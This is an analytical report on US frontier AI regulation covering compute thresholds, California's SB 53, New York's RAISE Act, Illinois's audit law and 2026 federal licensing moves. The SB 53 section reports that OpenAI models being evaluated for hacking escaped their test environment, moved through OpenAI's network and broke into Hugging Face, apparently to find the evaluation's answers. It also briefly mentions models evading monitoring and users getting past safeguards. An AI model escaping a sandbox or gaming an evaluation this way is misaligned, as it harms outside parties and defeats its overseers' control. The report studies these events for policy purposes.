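President Biden adopted the threshold by executive order, without Congress, so President Trump could remove it the same way. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule on regular reporting. He had promised to repeal the whole order, so the threshold wasn't the reason. By then state legislators had copied the 10^26 threshold into their bills, where it remained.

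The states also inherited the assumption that more computing power means a more dangerous model. This was a fair approximation in 2023, when developers improved their models largely by making them bigger, but it has since become less reliable. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces scores from a capability index that Anthropic published in December. GPT-4.5, one of the three models on Epoch's list, scored 137, while OpenAI's o3, which isn't on the list, scored 149. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, although Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick that it was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that price, it would not have met SB 1047's cost test either.

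Reinforcement learning explains part of the gap. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127. The laws that count reinforcement learning add its operations to the total, but each of those operations may raise capability more than one used in the first stage.

### Do the laws still catch frontier models?

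Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's rule that reinforcement learning counts therefore doesn't by itself bring these models above 10^26.

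Because earlier training counts toward the total, an update could push a model over a threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning before release. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. If the company then uses 2 × 10^25 more on an update, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model. Both versions are well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. SB 1047 had no explicit rule for adding up such rounds, and its separate fine-tuning trigger applied only to models that were already covered.

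A company that builds each new model from scratch restarts the count of training operations. It could also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The EU counts the operations used to generate that data, while California's definition mentions only training and later modifications.

SB 53 applies to a company once it has trained, or started to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations. In the same online discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above the threshold and several Opus models were below it. If he is right, Anthropic must publish a safety framework as a large frontier developer. But according to the National Law Review, the law requires a report on a model's release only for frontier models, so those Opus models wouldn't need one. A rival that kept all its models below the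 threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable the models were.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much compute a model was trained with. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models. After Anthropic's announcement, he revised his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. A state official without access to the company's records could make the same mistake.

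When SB 53 passed, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, described the law's yearly review as protection against cheaper computing pushing more and more developers over the compute threshold. That may yet happen, because companies are still planning larger training runs. For now, though, the law probably covers the largest models and misses others that are nearly as capable.

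### The fight over a lower number

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. According to the Chinese site IT之家, McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

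David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, attacked the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOPs, in October, when a federal bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than large ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

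Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison by showing that some frontier models used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold. But Sacks's point about cost still holds. Training with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. Anthropic is probably covered already, so the law would mostly add its smaller competitors. Keeping the $500 million revenue test would spare them the heaviest duties. A sponsor who lowers the threshold without such a test would lose much of what made thresholds easy to pass.

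### Other ways to choose models

A threshold based on **revenue or spending** would be the easiest alternative to pass, because accountants can check it and legislators have already accepted it as an added test. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of compute. It covers developers that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Revenue alone is a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory can raise billions and train a powerful model before it sells anything. A revenue threshold would also cover large companies whose models are far behind the frontier, and those companies would join the opposition.

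**Designation by an agency** copes better with unexpected risks. The EU's AI Office can put a model below the 10^25 threshold in the strictest category if it poses a systemic risk. California's legislators considered a much weaker version, in which the attorney general could propose covering smaller developers but would need a new law to do it, and left even that out of SB 53. Designation is harder to pass than a fixed threshold because no developer can be sure of being exempt, so companies that a threshold wouldn't affect have a reason to lobby against it. Legislators also have to trust whoever runs the agency. Designation is more likely to pass as a backup to a compute threshold than as the only basis for regulation.

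**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but a threshold based on them would probably be the hardest to enact. A developer may not know the result until it has paid for the training, which was the complaint against SB 1047's benchmark clause. Somebody also has to choose and update the tests, and CAISI has neither the staff nor the legal power to test every candidate model. A proposed California ballot measure would have created a new commission partly to define such a threshold, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), so its backers had to win support for a new regulator as well as for AI rules.

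OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies base limits on themselves on how well their models predict text. Kaplan objects that this measure misses the gains from reinforcement learning and that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train their models or measure their predictions. He prefers to combine several measures, including how well a model evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That would describe the risk better, but developers and legislators would have more to dispute with each added measure.

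A more feasible compromise is to keep compute as a first filter and test only the models above it. With a filter at 10^25 and a revenue test, small firms would still know in advance that the heaviest duties didn't apply to them. But the agency would have to examine more models than under a 10^26 threshold, and the sponsor would have to find the money for that.

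## Why did transparency laws pass when stricter bills failed?

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later adopted use the same compute threshold as SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. They differ from it mainly in what covered developers have to do. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, while the later laws mostly require disclosure.

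In California and New York, legislators passed stricter rules, but the governors objected to them. California's bill was SB 1047, and New York's would have barred developers from releasing models they had found too dangerous.

### California's second attempt

After the veto, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener tried again in early 2025 with SB 53, which at first only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In March the experts' draft recommended disclosure of risks, independent evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). The experts published the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June, and in July Wiener used it to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill. He dropped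 the plan to make developers liable for harm, and ended one announcement with "No liability", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted.

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee then made the bill stricter by adding independent audits. Developers wouldn't have needed an audit until 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, but Wiener removed the requirement in early September. The official analysis, California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the other changes. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Developers would have to report some kinds of incident only if the incident had caused harm. They would send the state's Office of Emergency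 Services confidential summaries of the risks of models they used internally, instead of publishing them.

The largest developers still had to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. Employees kept their protection, and CalCompute stayed in the bill.

It is unclear who asked for which cut. A California State Assembly analysis describes the changes only as addressing opponents' concerns. Adam Billen of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, told a committee that the changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). San Francisco Public Press (2026) asked for records of Wiener's contacts with industry, but Wiener didn't respond and the legislature's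 officials refused to release them.

After the cuts, the state chamber of commerce and two technology groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. The state Senate accepted the final text 29–8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025), and Newsom signed it at the end of September.

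### What the expert report contributed

The report probably made SB 53 harder for Newsom to veto, since Wiener could present the bill as following the advice of the governor's own experts. Anthropic also pointed out in its letter of support that the bill followed the experts' approach of "trust but verify".

But opponents quoted the report too. It warned against selecting companies by size, because a small developer such as DeepSeek can build a powerful model. The trade associations used that passage to attack the bill's $500 million revenue test. The report also called independent risk assessment "essential", yet the final law only makes developers disclose whether they used outside assessors. So negotiators seem to have taken the bill's subjects from the report but decided for themselves how strict it would be.

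### How New York's bill became a version of California's

When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he wrote that AI laboratories needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators removed the third-party reviews and the whistleblower protections before they passed the bill in June 2025, so Governor Kathy Hochul can't have cut them. Bores's office thought state labour law already provided most of the whistleblower protections.

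The bill that reached Hochul still required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to enact after the governor signs a bill. In December, Governor Hochul's office crossed out the bill's whole text and replaced it with a near copy of California's SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025)). The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and a new state office to oversee developers. They also got some firmer wording, so that a safety plan must explain how a developer will "handle" risks, not just "approach" them (City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs,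 but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025)). The office can write regulations and charges developers fees to cover its costs. SB 53 provides for neither. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the fines fell by 90%.

The final bill also weakened the 72-hour reporting requirement. The original version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. According to San Francisco Public Press, the final version requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, a change copied from California. Developers would therefore not have to report a theft until after it had hurt someone.

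Bores's co-sponsor, state Senator Andrew Gounardes, told the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that venture capitalists had pressured the sponsors heavily. Groups backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for advertisements and text messages against the bill. Supporters and opponents of the bill both helped raise money for Hochul's re-election, so donations alone don't explain which side she took.

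### Why Illinois kept the audits

Illinois began with a stricter bill too. Senator Mary Edly-Allen first proposed requiring companies to have child-protection plans for their chatbots and to report incidents involving children. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that she dropped this bill in favor of SB 315, citing "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. Moore doesn't say whose red lines they were. OpenAI and Anthropic both had lobbyists in the state capital, but Anthropic had supported a House bill with the same child-protection duties.

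SB 315 copied most of its duties from California and New York and added a yearly independent audit. The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, complained that audits were expensive and would break an understanding that the first three states would follow the same framework. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the text to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor.

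The sponsor answered such complaints by amending the audit requirement at the request of Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a safety group. The amendments set out who could be an auditor and what an audit had to include, protected companies' confidential information and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028 (Capitol News Illinois, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The bill then passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

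The companies' positions are a better explanation for Illinois's success than lighter demands, since California's audits would have started two years later than Illinois's. In September 2025 Anthropic was the only major developer that publicly supported SB 53. By May 2026 OpenAI was also testifying for a state frontier bill, and Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The audits are also fairly narrow. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes them as checking whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

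| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care | None | None | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the May draft |
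| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |

CSIS gives SB 315's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, not 72 hours. All three newer laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

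### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the new laws cost developers less. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many of its rivals, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. The fines were also smaller. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million or more, because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train.

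Companies' practices varied more than Anthropic's letter implied. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. But SB 53 doesn't prescribe tests, so a firm that tested very little could comply by describing what it did.

Low cost explains developers' acceptance of SB 53 better than it explains their support for a law in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic backed a more demanding bill eight months later. It also doesn't explain why a governor would care about the cost to developers, since Newsom signed SB 53 even though the trade associations opposed it to the end.

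Wiener's change of strategy is part of the answer. He told KQED (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*) that he had worked with the governor to write a meaningful bill "that he would sign". The New York sponsors instead passed a strict bill and left Hochul to object, yet they ended up with a law much like California's and slightly stronger in places. The two states' rules may explain why both approaches worked. Hochul could sign the bill in exchange for later changes, known as chapter amendments. Newsom could only sign or veto the bill as passed, so Wiener had to make his concessions before the final vote. A sponsor who copied the New York approach in a state without chapter amendments would risk a veto.

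The third explanation is that states wanted to set a standard before Congress did. Wiener told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would send "a very, very loud signal around the country" and that he didn't expect a federal law soon. Hochul said New York was setting the national standard, and OpenAI praised the Illinois bill for helping create a "de facto nationwide approach". But Congress also hadn't regulated frontier models when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so this can't explain why California enacted SB 53 and not SB 1047.

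The text of SB 53 spread partly because developers already had to comply with it. A second law with the same duties would cost them almost nothing, while a different law would require separate legal work and procedures. Developers therefore had a reason to promote California's wording in other states, even if they would have preferred no state law at all. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard.

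Four bills are too few to separate these explanations reliably, especially since SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in its duties, its fines and the way Wiener negotiated it. The New York case suggests that what the governor would accept mattered most. To forecast the next state law, an analyst should find out what the governor would sign, then check how far the bill departs from the rules developers already follow.

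### What SB 53 has produced so far

Only California's law was in force in 2026. Its most visible results are the frameworks and model reports that developers post on their websites. The number of incidents reported isn't public, because developers report them confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and the office's first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and the two sides disagreed about which safeguards OpenAI's own framework required for such a model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI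 under it.

A more serious test came in July. According to KQED, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the evaluation's answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

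SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state what happened. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The earlier draft might have covered more of what happened, but the September 2025 amendments narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

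Newsom responded to this and similar incidents in September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November his administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Earlier in the year, CSIS had found that shutdown requirements had lost support and that none of the newer state bills included one.

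These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of stricter rules disagree about whether laws like SB 53 help them. Discussing the Illinois bill, Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether such laws would be a "springboard" to stronger ones or would make modest standards the long-term norm.

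Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) mainly objects that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Under SB 53 a company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its promises but not for promising too little. So a developer has some reason to keep its promises vague. The Illinois audits don't remove this problem, because they check the company against its own plan. ARI wants a government agency to set mandatory standards and have a clear procedure for stopping the release of a model that fails them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also calls for a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, much like the one Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

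Defenders of light rules reply that nobody yet knows enough to say what "adequate" should mean. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a solution because it makes companies produce the evidence later laws will need. Some of them also helped write the 2025 expert report, so they are partly defending their own design. Wiener gave a more political reason for acting early. He told the Assembly committee that if the state did nothing and an AI system caused a disaster, the public reaction could crush innovation. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures.

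The argument from evidence holds only if the law produces the right evidence. The Hugging Face break-in was close to an ideal case for SB 53, but the law didn't produce a report on it. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident themselves, and a company that preferred to stay silent could have. With the audits gone, the law also relied more on trust than on verification. SB 813 and AB 1405 may correct some of that.

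New York offers evidence for both sides. Before Hochul acted, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders thought a veto was unlikely, especially after California passed SB 53, but feared that she would weaken the bill. Hochul did weaken the bill, but she signed it. California's law seems to have made it easier for her to sign something, and it gave her a weaker text to demand. Bores was more hopeful, saying the changes he won had proved SB 53 "merely a first step".

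Since then, Illinois has added audits and California has started work on stronger rules, which favors the first-step view. But Mythos and the July break-in might have led to new rules even if SB 53 had never passed. The first-step view could also quickly prove wrong if Congress made the duties in current state laws a national standard and stopped states from going further.

The hypothetical bills in the first section give a rough idea of how much damage a modest law would have to do to be a bad first step. The strong bill had a 20% chance of adoption and a 36% chance of working if adopted, or 7.2% overall. The weak bill had a 60% chance of adoption and an 8% chance of working if adopted. Suppose the sponsor tries the weak bill first and returns with the strong one only if the weak one passes. If q is the strong bill's chance of adoption at that point, the chance that at least one of them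 works is:

0.60 × (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.36 × q)

This equals 7.2% when q is about 12%. So the sponsor would do slightly better by starting with the weak law even if it cut the strong bill's chances from 20% to 13%. The calculation leaves out harm that could happen during the wait, which may be long. Illinois adopted its audit requirement almost two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and developers won't have to comply with it until 2028.

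## Is licensing of frontier models politically possible?

Licensing would require a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a model, which the state transparency laws don't do. Congress has never voted on a licensing system for AI. But in 2026 the Trump administration held back two companies' models without a licensing law, and by December there were three bills in Congress that would let the government block a release.

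### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license models above some level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards.

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It could also audit those companies. The framework was very short and didn't settle the hardest question, which is what a developer would have to show to get a licence.

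A group of U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, made a more detailed proposal. Their bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. Romney introduced it about two weeks before the congressional term ended in January 2025, so it had no chance of passing.

By then licensing was losing its best-known supporter, Altman. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

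### The objections

Many critics suspected that OpenAI wanted licences to keep competitors out, as Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. Altman had proposed exempting smaller companies, but a start-up that succeeds will eventually need a licence too, from officials its established rivals already know well. Published criteria and fixed deadlines would make favouritism harder, but companies with large legal departments would still have an advantage.

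Developers of open-weight models had a different worry, that a cautious regulator might refuse every open-weight frontier model and leave the technology to a few companies. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Supporters of licensing reply that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the fact that it can't be recalled is a good reason to examine it before release. This reply is strong for American models but weaker for Chinese ones, because a US licensing agency can't stop a company in Hangzhou from putting its weights online.

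The free-speech objection depends on how courts classify a model. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require permission before someone can publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licences for encryption source code were a prior restraint, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could argue that model weights are also code. The government could answer that people read source code to learn from it, while hardly anyone can learn from reading billions of weights, so a licence regulates what the model does.

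Even if a court treated a licence as a restraint on speech, the law might survive with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. An AI bill can include similar protections, but they would slow the agency down, and an agency with few experts might lose cases it ought to win.

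The lack of experts was a separate objection to licensing, and it still seems to hold, given CAISI's small size. But governments can run some kind of approval system. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Chinese officials mostly check for forbidden content, which is much easier than finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

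These objections probably did less to stop licensing than its lack of powerful supporters, and Congress never had to decide whether the objections were correct. Blumenthal and Hawley didn't control the Senate floor, and Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's order, which only required developers to report on their models.

### How the government held back models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but chose to withhold it from the public because of its hacking abilities. This was the first restriction on a frontier model that year. Officials then began to discuss how the government could examine such models before release.

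President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, setting up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. An earlier draft would have given the government access to certain models 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order also created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, in which industry participation is also voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

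Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence after all, though only for exports. The department sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular product now requires an export licence. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and followed researchers' discovery that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mills calls it the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule to do so in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal two days before companies had to comply.

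The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. This was a request, not an order, but OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic.

On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the signing as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined a White House accord and made four commitments, but set no dates for them. By October 9 the White House had unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

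The dates came on December 3, after the task force met the companies. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

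### Is this "de facto licensing"?

Some people describe the administration's actions as de facto licensing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from ARI, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to replace this practice with a statute, so it has a reason to stress how arbitrary the practice is.

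A licensing system normally has a defined group of people who must apply, criteria for approval, an official who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The actions of 2026 have some of these features:

| Action | Who had to comply | Published criteria | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Nobody | No | No |
| June 12 letter | Anthropic | No | Only exports, by law |
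| GPT-5.6 request | Nobody, by law | No | Only if OpenAI agreed |
| September accord | Nobody, by law | Four broad commitments | No |

The letter comes closest to a licence because it was binding, and it probably restricted more than sales abroad. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a company with foreign engineers and customers can't easily confine the effects of such an order to other countries. The letter was also hard to challenge, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review.

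The request to OpenAI is harder to classify. If the company thought that refusing would bring a letter like Anthropic's, the request worked much like an order. If OpenAI already had doubts about the model and would have delayed it anyway, the request changed little. A refusal would have been the best test, since the government would have had to use a formal power or give in.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what Anthropic faced in June, and perhaps of what OpenAI faced. The term doesn't fit the accord well, because a company that hires an auditor still decides when to release a model. It is also misleading about the rest of the industry, because developers the government hasn't contacted don't have to apply to anyone, whereas a licensing law would apply to every developer above a threshold.

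The practice could end more easily than a statute, which is the important difference for a forecaster. The president can stop making requests without telling anyone, and his successor could do the same in January 2029. A statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it. The events of 2026 refute the claim that a Republican administration would never hold back an American model, but they don't show that Congress will adopt licensing.

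They also changed what companies would get if Congress did nothing. Suppose a developer expects the government to hold back one in four of its models for six months each. The average delay would be one and a half months per model, and the company couldn't plan for it. A licence with a firm 30-day deadline would delay each model by one month, so the developer should prefer the licence. If it expected the government to hold back only one model in ten, the average delay would be about 18 days, and it might prefer the informal system.

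The president has a reason to oppose a licensing law. His officials can now restrict a model without publishing their criteria or defending them in court. A law with criteria, deadlines and appeals would take away some of that freedom.

### Three bills that would let the government block a release

In the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan combined a transparency law with an emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control.

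The power had tight limits, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These protections resemble those in *Freedman*, so the power would have a fairly good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

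That July text also made the emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would probably like this clause because it could prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received, and Trump may dislike it for the same reason.

On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. His December bill goes further by requiring approval before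 a release.

The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
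| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Model must meet government safety standards | Government must approve the model |
| Who may block a release | The government, if a model is dangerous | The commerce secretary | The government, by refusing approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a model cannot be released until the government approves it. Under an emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, the developer can release the model unless the secretary acts in time. An understaffed agency would therefore make MONITOR stricter, because models would have to wait for review, and FRONTIER weaker, because models could be released without it.

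In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE the strongest of the three, although only MONITOR is a full licensing system. SAFE's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. A licence that covered only public release would miss much of this, because a company can use a dangerous model in its own laboratory for months before selling it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act deals with part of the same problem by adding a category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains more powerful successors.

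A licensing bill's start dates could matter as much as the powers it grants. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other duties would begin only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill on July 1, 2027, those duties would start on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before a new president took office. The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verification organisations. MONITOR also relies on such organisations, so its approvals couldn't begin until the government had found enough of them to do the testing. The sponsor of a licensing bill must therefore decide what developers may do in the meantime. If they must wait until the system is ready, the bill becomes a temporary ban on new frontier models, which would be much harder to pass.

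### What the people who must agree have said

None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the party is preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced models. This is encouraging for FRONTIER and MONITOR, since both rely on independent testers, but it is weaker evidence on whether Democrats would vote for a licence.

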